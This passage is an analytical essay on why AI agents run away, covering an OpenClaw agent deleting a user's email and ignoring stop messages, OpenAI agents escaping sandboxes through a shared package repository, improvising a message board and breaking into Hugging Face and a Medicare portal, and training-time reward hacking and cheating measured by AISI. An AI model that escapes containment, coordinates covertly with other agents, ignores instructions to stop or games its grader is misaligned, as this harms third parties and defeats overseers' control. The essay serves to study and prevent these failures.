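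Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it. The tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. If the risk per minute were constant, they would be only about three times shorter (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant risk in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis that the risk declines as an agent proceeds.

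A declining risk would weaken the compounding argument, because the later steps of a long run would be safer than the earlier ones. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success rate against task length can't show such a decline. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length, and at great lengths agents complete mostly the easy ones. The average risk can therefore appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, giving them the same task at two lengths. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of this drop, which fits Newport's remark about clutter.

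All this work mainly measures whether agents get things right, while Newport's claim is about whether they do things nobody would accept. An agent that loses count of a running total harms nobody. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored that run as solved. The agents that got into Hugging Face were also performing very well in the technical sense. Greater reliability could even make things worse, since a more reliable agent will carry a bad plan further before it fails.

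### Summer Yue's inbox

The best evidence that the loop itself can cause a failure comes from a much smaller incident. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she reported that the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then started deleting her email. She sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to stop it from the Mac mini it was running on.

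OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Yue called it her own "rookie mistake", according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026).

This explanation comes from Yue herself, and it is incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she told people on X she might have missed something. A lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after the agent received three new messages telling it to stop.

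Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* by staging a similar inbox job 100 times. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it for suggestions with the same kind of condition attached. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

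| Stage of the session | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user restating the condition | 13 of 100 |

The condition remained in the summary in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (about 37%).

The last two rows make the cleaner comparison, because both started from the same summary and the same mailbox. Restating the condition cut the rate of harm by 17 percentage points, so losing it matters. But in 13 sessions the agent deleted emails even though the latest message contained the user's condition, and in most of the sessions where the summary had dropped the condition, the agent didn't delete anything.

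Other agents lose rules in the same way, though not equally often. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had several models rebuild existing programs from scratch in the same harness. The prompt contained three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average the first summary dropped about one of the three and the tenth about two, even though the harness's instructions explicitly called for any constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so the model matters a good deal even for a fault that seems to come purely from the harness.

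Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions lost about 6% of users' statements about what to build, but 37% of their statements about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task and drops prohibitions because they are needed "only to continue correctly".

But this can't be a general explanation of runaway incidents. In the same experiments, the cheating started before the first compaction, while all the rules were still in the prompt. The fault is also fairly easy to fix. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model pick out the user's conditions as they came in and attach them to every summary, more than 90% of the conditions survived. A company could do this without giving up the agent loop.

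### AlphaFold, Cicero and Tesla

Newport's other main argument is a comparison with three AI systems that, he says, work "without any fear of “rogue” activity". Each system provides a rather different comparison.

AlphaFold doesn't act at all. It only makes predictions, and a person decides what to do with them.

Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in conversation. It uses a language model to write messages to the other players, but a separate planning program chooses the moves, and the messages have to fit the plan. This supports Newport's more careful claim, that the trouble comes from using a language model as the main source of plans. Newport remarks that Cicero has never tried to talk an opponent into giving it access to the internet, but its planner could only choose among legal moves on a board, so it could not have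 used such access anyway. Peter Park and colleagues later documented cases in which Cicero broke promises to its allies, although Meta had tried to make it honest.

Tesla's driving system is the only one of the three that acts in an open setting, because its neural networks control a car in traffic. Newport writes that no Tesla has ever decided to ignore traffic laws "to pursue its own goals". The claim depends on that final phrase, because the software has broken traffic laws. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software let them roll through stop signs, which its engineers had intended. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after reports of Teslas running red lights and driving into the wrong lane. For most of its history the system has also required a driver who is ready to take over, and OpenAI's agents lacked that supervision.

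Tesla's software, AlphaFold and the Diplomacy-playing system Cicero all have a narrower job and far fewer tools than a coding agent. Comparing them with a coding agent therefore can't show that the language model makes the difference, because the scope of the job and the tools available also differ.

A better test would keep a loop but remove the language model, and older research comes close to this. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent with no language model to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% higher on average than human players. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgments of whether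 it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to position itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

These agents also observed, acted and observed again, so they don't rule out the loop as a cause. But they suggest that rewarding a system for a score can produce cheating without any plausible but unacceptable text. They did no harm because they could only press the buttons of a game. A language model, by contrast, can use a command line, a stranger's web server or a cloud provider's controls without having been built for any of them.

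That versatility is also why Newport's alternatives haven't satisfied his critics. For cybersecurity, he recommends an interactive system in which a person consults a model trained on hacking and then decides what to do. One reader replied that having a human approve every request doesn't scale, and that narrow systems aren't transforming software development the way agents are. Another pointed out that Alphabet owns AlphaFold's maker and that Elon Musk controls both Tesla and a company that builds language models. Both owners could easily adopt those non-language designs if they were better at general planning.

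These replies are about whether agents are worth having, so Newport could accept them and still hold his claim about causes. But they count against his suggestion that companies favour language models because those are what they sell.

### Keeping the loop but limiting it

Several designs fall between running a loop unattended for days and giving it up altogether. If one of them prevented incidents while keeping most of the loop's usefulness, that would be a reason to blame particular harnesses rather than the loop itself.

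One approach is to settle the plan before the agent reads anything it can't trust. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. The second extracts information from the emails or web pages but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a set of rules.

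The researchers designed CaMeL to stop prompt injection, but it also takes away most of an agent's freedom to improvise. With a plan of this kind, the PocketOS agent could not have run into a credentials problem and decided on the spot to delete a storage volume. The program would have stopped with an error, and someone would have had to look at it. But a lot of useful work is hard to plan in advance. A programmer tracking down a bug, for example, doesn't know the next step until they have seen the result of the previous one.

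Another approach is to have something other than the agent check its work. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, many of the failures they studied could have been addressed by independent judges that read the evidence the agents had ignored, or by a statement of the task's limits written at the start. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. But good judges are scarce. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best succeeded less than a third of the time. A small model they trained for this did better. When they used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. However, picking the best attempt can't restore anything the rejected attempts deleted.

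The most striking answer to the compounding argument comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. That takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and it made no mistakes. MAKER gives each move to a fresh model call that sees only what it needs for that move. It keeps asking for further answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

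P(correct) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a system without voting would almost certainly fail within a thousand moves. With k = 4, the error rate drops to about one in 100 million moves, and a run of a million moves has about a 99% chance of containing no errors.

So a very long chain of language model outputs doesn't have to drift, even when software acts on every one. But the puzzle is a favourable case, because the researchers defined every step in advance and each has a single right answer. Voting can also make results worse. If a model gives the acceptable answer only 40% of the time, the same formula shows that a vote with k = 3 lowers that to about 23%. Voting removes random errors, but it also reinforces whatever answer the model already tends to give. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a vote among them would have approved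 it.

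## The case that developers were negligent

The negligence explanation relies on facts about what OpenAI's staff noticed and what they could have done. In the six weeks before the attack, staff noticed three times that agents were using the package repository in ways nobody had authorised. The agents on the message board would have voted for the attack, but staff could have overruled them at any time by ending the evaluation.

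### Duty, breach, causation and harm

In law, negligence has four elements. The defendant must have owed the injured party a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused harm. A company can therefore be careless without being legally negligent if nobody is harmed or the harm would have happened anyway.

Breach and causation matter most for explaining an incident, while duty matters mainly to lawyers. Courts readily accept that people have a duty to take care not to injure strangers or damage their property. They are more reluctant to recognize a duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss, which makes up much of the cost of a break-in.

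A well-known test for breach comes from a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been on board, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump her out. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone on the barge during working hours. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is a breach if

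B < P × L

Most precautions lower a risk without removing it, so B should really be compared with the expected loss that the precaution prevents:

B < (P without it − P with it) × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-in would cost its victims $100 million, and that a monitor would cut the chance of one from 5% to 1%. The monitor is then worth up to (0.05 − 0.01) × $100 million = $4 million. A company is in breach if it goes without the monitor to save $1 million, but not if the monitor would have cost it $6 million.

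P is the probability that a reasonable company would have estimated at the time, so it changes with every warning. The monitor in this example prevents four-fifths of break-ins. If the company had good reason to put the risk at one in a thousand, the monitor would be worth only $80,000. Once staff found agents outside their sandboxes, the monitor might be worth millions.

A precaution is also worth less when others are in place. Suppose that cutting a repository's connection to the internet would prevent 90% of break-ins. Disconnecting it would be worth $4.5 million with no other precautions, but only $900,000 once the monitor has lowered the risk to 1%. This can justify leaving out a precaution, but only if the company has actually taken others.

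Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, and judges usually tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to do it for the Hugging Face attack. Still, it's often possible to tell whether a precaution was cheap and whether it would have helped.

### The critics

Higgins makes the most suspicious version of the argument. He infers from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that nobody had restricted the company's agents from hacking outside servers, and he suggests that OpenAI "wanted to see if the agents would take that step". But in the post, Altman mentions only a review of how agents used their internet access, not what limits they had. In the Hugging Face case, both the sandbox and the task's rules set limits. If OpenAI had secretly wanted its agents to break out, the incident would have been an experiment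 on other people's computers, which is worse than negligence and wouldn't count as a runaway incident. Nothing that OpenAI or the outside investigators have published supports Higgins's suggestion.

Newport thinks the companies ran such agents unsupervised for the "marketing juice" of a high place on a hacking leaderboard. If they carry on, he writes, "the damage you cause is your fault". In Hand's terms, he is arguing that B was tiny, because the world would have lost very little if OpenAI had never run the test. OpenAI replies that it needs such tests to decide which safeguards a model should have before release. That seems a decent reason to run the tests, but it doesn't explain why nobody supervised them.

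The harshest criticism comes from network security professionals. In October 2026 the trade publication CSO Online interviewed about half a dozen of them for *AI agents aren't going rogue, frontier labs are skipping security basics*. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post whose author describes itself as an AI, quotes several of their remarks. Gary McGraw, who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said the leading AI companies "are not as good as they think they are". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, was tired of hearing "Oops, we don't know how they got out" after every incident. He thought the Hugging Face attack had less to do with clever agents than with a badly configured sandbox, in which "there literally was a hole". Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND pointed out that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody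 noticed".

These professionals say the companies treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, where they consider themselves the experts, and so reject advice from people who have been building sandboxes for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CSO Online's request for comment.

Lee's remark about a hole needs some qualification, because the agents got through the repository using flaws that its manufacturer didn't know about. But OpenAI had decided to give agents in supposedly separate sandboxes a shared service with a route to the internet, and it was testing those agents on their ability to break into software. Anyone could have seen the danger without knowing about a particular flaw. Cybersecurity researchers James Shires and Max Smeets, quoted by the security company Adaptive Security, make the general point that a sandbox "is not meaningfully isolated just because its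 designers intended it to be".

Michael Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, takes a more moderate position in an article by ReversingLabs, another security company. He calls the attack a milestone in what AI can do, but he also blames OpenAI for switching off the model's safeguards, telling it to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and failing to isolate the test properly. The two claims are consistent, because the more capable OpenAI believed its model to be, the larger P was and the more the company should have spent on containing it.

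### OpenAI's precautions

Many of OpenAI's research agents shared a repository login that let them upload files as well as fetch packages. This conflicted with least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. In late June, agents used the login to gain administrator access. Replacing it can't have been very hard, because OpenAI removed it from new research jobs within about a day of deciding to.

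It is less clear that the shared login caused the attack on Hugging Face. The login was gone by July, and the agents built another board and reached the internet anyway. But it may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI notes that the agents that started the July board ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board and route to the internet existed. If training had rewarded agents for using them, removing the login would not have undone that training.

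The lack of monitoring is a stronger example of a breach of duty. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents. Extending that monitoring to these evaluations would have taken computing power and engineering time, but no new invention. The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI says that the monitor it runs now would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The gap in coverage extended beyond one hacking test. METR reported in October 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began.

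OpenAI probably somewhat overestimates what the monitor would have done. The company improved its detection after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the monitor it had in early July might not have done as well. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who answered the one on 27 June let the run continue.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Previously, the evaluation continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. A monitor would very likely have prevented the attack if the new rule had been in place, but it might not have if staff had responded to its alarms with the judgment they showed in June.

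The decision on 27 June is hard to defend under the Hand formula. Responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, so estimating P no longer meant guessing what a future model might do. The burden of stopping was a delay to one evaluation. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is also scathing about the first sighting of the board in late May, writing in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that an internal team saw it "but did nothing about it".

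The restart in July is even harder to defend, because by then responders had found signs of a complete takeover of the repository. Their repair, which Green calls a "band-aid", blocked the flaw, withdrew the shared login and limited the requests that agents could send. It worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But the rebuilt repository could still reach the internet, so the agents needed only one more flaw, which they found within two days.

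Two weeks later, on 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes, and it later completed the repair by removing the repository from that environment. It could have taken both steps on 5 July, or at least kept the hacking tests off until it had. This would have delayed some research, because agents often need to install software, but OpenAI could have reduced the delay by loading the packages in advance onto a server with no outside connection.

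Green also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the repository on an operating system with an unpatched, publicly known flaw. This was careless, but it didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents exploited the flaw on 19 July, six days after that attack had ended, to get further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's mistakes that summer support the negligence explanation of the attack only if they contributed to it.

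Simple instructions might have helped too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym attacked systems outside the task. With the harness and system prompt from its commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the plainer prompts used in research. These are preliminary experiments by the company itself, but they support Higgins's view that OpenAI had an easy remedy. The remedy might not have prevented the breach, since 1% of the 700 or so attackers is seven, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

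Others besides OpenAI could have taken more care. Hugging Face's servers had flaws, and somebody had left users' credentials in a public dataset. Hand's formula also applies to victims. The owner of the *Anna C* lost a barge, but the court reduced what the owner could recover because nobody had been on board. Carelessness by Hugging Face or its users might likewise reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, but it wouldn't remove it, because none of them had set thousands of hacking agents to work.

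### The Medicare portal

In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of this only in September. Better sandboxes would not have been the obvious remedy in this case. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

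Higgins quotes New York Times coverage of the breach, in which researchers said the AI systems had been assigned fairly mundane data collection. When the systems had trouble getting data from websites, they turned to hacking techniques. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that most of the activity the company had reviewed involved routine research tasks, such as using public web content to answer questions. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's models often consult government sites because they treat those sites as authoritative.

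An agent that collects data from websites needs internet access, so cutting it off would have made the task impossible. The relevant precautions are clear instructions about what the agent may do to a site that doesn't provide the data, and a monitor or reviewer that detects when the agent starts attacking a site. A reviewer that checks only risky actions can let ordinary page requests through without delay, so B need not be large here either.

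The case also shows that negligence is narrower in law than in everyday use. If the direct effects were minor, there may be very little harm for anyone to sue over, however careless the company was. But OpenAI's precautions would have been the same if the agent had found something more sensitive behind the same weakness, so an incident that did little harm is as useful as a disaster for explaining why agents run away.

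The delay can't have caused the breach in June, but it is a separate failing because it left the Australian government unable to check its systems or warn anyone for about three months. OpenAI was reviewing a very large number of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in publishing the results. How far the size of that review excuses the delay depends on when OpenAI first knew about the portal. If it found out in September, it was at fault for not watching the agent in June, and if it found out earlier, it was also at fault for withholding what it knew.

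### Unknown flaws, hindsight and common practice

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents got out by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. Its technical report describes controls that balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". A company can't patch a flaw it has never heard of, and some of OpenAI's controls worked. On 9 July, its outbound network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet until it found a way round them through the repository.

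But negligence law doesn't generally require a defendant to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody would have expected an explosion, but held the defendants liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable. Similarly, OpenAI didn't have to predict which flaw an agent would find. It was testing whether its agents could exploit software, and it had put a large piece of software between them and the internet. The agents had already got through that software in May and in June. A monitor would also have been useful whichever flaw they chose, because monitoring for the behaviour doesn't require knowing the flaw.

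The coordination between agents gives OpenAI a better excuse. On a SANS panel, the security analyst Rich Mogull said swarming was the only new behaviour in the incident. But the industry had some reason to expect agents to affect each other. In June, the month before the attack, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) described agents that could carry out long sequences of actions autonomously and interact with other agents. OpenAI is a founding member of the forum. Security companies also knew of individual agents leaving their test environments. In one example given to Axios, an agent exploited a misconfigured firewall and started scanning other systems.

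The second defence is hindsight. OpenAI admits only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and some of the record does look worse now than it could have at the time. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository. On 13 and 26 May, agents on other research tasks used Hugging Face credentials that strangers had accidentally made public. Both episodes now look like precursors to the July attack, although OpenAI has found no evidence that the use of credentials was connected to it. OpenAI describes all this as findings from its later investigation. Nothing in the report suggests that staff knew in May, so it would be unfair to judge their decisions as if they had.

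The warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July are different, because employees saw them at the time. OpenAI says its leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the message board when they approved the repairs. That helps explain the decision but is a weak excuse, because courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by passing information on badly.

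The third defence, for which there is plenty of evidence, is that other laboratories worked in much the same way. Anthropic's agents got into outside systems after a misconfigured test, and Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three outside systems in May by guessing logins or reusing credentials it found in public, as Hermes recounts. If nobody in an industry takes a precaution, singling out one company for omitting it may seem harsh.

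Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in 1932. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. A prudent master with a working radio receiver would have heard the weather forecasts and taken shelter. Only one tug line regularly supplied receivers, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway because receivers were cheap and reliable. He wrote that a whole calling may lag in adopting new devices, and that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Formally the court found the tugs unseaworthy, but lawyers cite the case for negligence in general.

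Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and it is stronger evidence when a precaution is new, expensive or of doubtful value. It would be a fair defence if someone criticised OpenAI for not building a sandbox that could survive any unknown flaw. It is a weak defence on monitoring, because OpenAI already had monitoring tools and was using them elsewhere in the company. It is also irrelevant to the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. Those were responses to particular warnings, and other companies' habits were no guide to whether OpenAI should continue an evaluation that had just taken over one of its servers.

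### Why the agents tried

All of this makes a strong case that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness let the harm reach Hugging Face. It explains much less about why the attack happened. A missing monitor doesn't give an agent a reason to look for a scorer's code on another company's servers. Sancho observes that OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

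Wallach's example of good practice is the French company Mistral. When it launched its Large 4 model in October 2026, Mistral mentioned that the model had tried to operate outside its test environment and that the company had cut it off. According to Hermes, Wallach's point is that Mistral was monitoring its model. The case is good evidence that supervision prevents harm, although Mistral had already had a summer of warnings from other companies. But its model made the attempt despite the company's care. The difference between Mistral and OpenAI can explain why one incident ended early and the other lasted for days, but not why both companies' models behaved this way.

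Green reports that in late September, two months after OpenAI had begun tightening its network, the company paused training runs of its latest internal model because it had caught an agent getting round the limits to use an outside chatbot. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers from METR and Redwood Research don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Their view is compatible with most of what the security professionals say, because a company needs good containment even more if its agents keep looking for a way out and will exploit any lapse.

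The negligence explanation could also extend to training. Companies choose what to reward, and OpenAI trained its internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, then gave it tasks it could not complete by permitted means. A careful developer might have noticed what this was teaching the model. But careless training explains the attack only if training made the model more inclined to cheat, and a company's security record can't establish that.

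## The case that the models' trained tendencies are the cause

A model can learn to cheat without anyone intending it to, because graders can't always tell a proper solution from an improper one. According to the model-tendency explanation, graders rewarded cheating so often in training that, by the time the models were run on ExploitGym, they already tended to look for a way around any task they couldn't solve.

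### How a broken task teaches cheating

OpenAI found an example when it reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. To check its work, it could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw in this setup that gave it access to the hidden program, which it copied into its submission. The copy matched, so the agent got a positive reward, and training made the same behaviour more likely.

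Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that the site showed a particular last-update time, but the interface had no setting for the time. The agent searched its environment until it found a way to take full control of the machine, then changed the time directly, and it also received a positive reward. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks, but it says that the scale of its runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to guarantee that every task has an intended solution.

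A small number of faulty tasks can have a large effect. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and only one of n attempts succeeds, by cheating. Its score is then

(1 − 1/n) / √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)) = √(n − 1)

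standard deviations above the average. With 64 attempts that is about 7.9, whereas if half the attempts had succeeded, each success would be only 1 above. If all 64 fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the task. So the only thing an impossible task can teach a model is how to cheat. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training procedure, and other procedures would give different figures, but any method that rewards only results has much the same problem.

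One reward changes a model very little, so a habit spreads only if the rewards keep coming. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation from population genetics, treating a behaviour rather like a gene that spreads if it gives its carriers an advantage. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of attempts, its log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). In the simplest equation of this type, each batch of training changes L by

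ΔL = c × g

where g is how far the behaviour's rewards are above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and c is a constant for the training set-up. Suppose c × g stays at 0.01. A behaviour that starts in one attempt in a thousand then needs about 690 batches to reach half of all attempts. If the grader marks the behaviour down, g is negative and the behaviour becomes rarer.

The Beam researchers estimated their constant from a single training run. The equation's predictions correlated fairly well with the actual gains in reward across 318 runs (r = 0.79). The researchers could also predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began.

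Training instills a habit only if the habit earns reward often enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models played a game about opening chests, in which a familiar key usually worked but the player sometimes had to switch to something else. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to switch when doing so earned more reward, and it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player. But when successful switches were rare, training made the models stick with the key, and they performed worse than before training.

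The paper calls this skill "switch after the default fails". Ordinary programming routinely rewards it, because a good programmer whose fix doesn't work tries another. A model might therefore learn the skill mainly from legitimate tasks and then use it to cheat. If so, repairing every broken task would reduce the cheating but not end it.

A grader that checks only results also never teaches an agent to stop. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a population of copies of an agent, in which copies survive if they did what people rewarded. Suppose that in some situation people reward finishing the task with probability p and reward holding back otherwise. If each copy finishes with probability f, the population grows fastest in the long run when f maximises

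p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

and the maximum is at f = p. A grader that looks only at completion rewards finishing every time. Then p = 1 in every situation, including those where a person would have wanted the agent to give up.

### What changed during OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI searched the reasoning traces, actions and outputs of millions of past runs to find out how common such behaviour had been. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Most cases were mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website or in the saved history of a code project, and OpenAI points out that it often wants agents to find clever shortcuts. During part of one training run for the internal research model, agents also became more likely to probe infrastructure outside their task, particularly when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken.

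The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among a few agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents improvised a channel when the tool was switched off. One agent would write a note into shared storage, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that another agent was present. OpenAI believes that this habit generalised from using the official tool and that training then reinforced it. By July, using a package repository as a message board was probably a fairly obvious step for its model.

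The agents ran in a loop both at the start of training and at the end, so the loop alone can't explain why they probed more later. This supports the model-tendency explanation. But later versions of the model were also more capable, and may have succeeded at things earlier versions would have done if they had known how. Later agents also had more to find, because others had been leaving notes and opening routes to the internet since May. Separating these possibilities would take a second training run without the shortcuts, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

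Agents joined the message board and the attack more often when their tasks were harder and they reasoned for longer, which fits a model that has learned to turn to worse methods as better ones run out. However, an agent with a small chance of joining at each step is more likely to join during a longer run, even if its inclinations never change. Harder tasks also tend to take more steps, so this could explain the effect of difficulty too.

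### Cheating across models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for the same behaviour in models it hadn't trained. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses hacking tests much like ExploitGym, each with a defined scope and rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules, and the agent took it to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A language model labelled the runs and may have missed some cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

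The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software to see whether it leaked the answer. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

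More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the rate of cheating depends substantially on how developers trained each model, including how they aligned it, and not just on raw capability. This inference is reasonable, but AISI made it without seeing the training. With only five models, a modest link between capability and cheating could also be hard to spot. The differences between models suggest that training matters. But all five cheated, which Newport would also predict, since they are all language models acting in a loop.

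One run had a lot in common with the July attack. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, which made it impossible. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked or broke, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. So a similar response to an impossible task occurred at a different organisation, whose better defences explain why there was no harm but not why the agent tried.

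### Working for the grader

A model that cheats might have learned separate tricks, or it might have learned a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. Researchers call the general habit reward-seeking. It is more worrying than separate tricks because it could carry over to tasks unlike any in training. It is also hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions.

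Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what models believe. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and some other authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, their measure is

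gap = logit R(grader wants f, other authority doesn't) − logit R(other authority wants f, grader doesn't)

where logit means log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each authority liked, never how AI models behave, so the model had nothing to imitate. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

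The method was first tried on three models deliberately trained to please, respectively, a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

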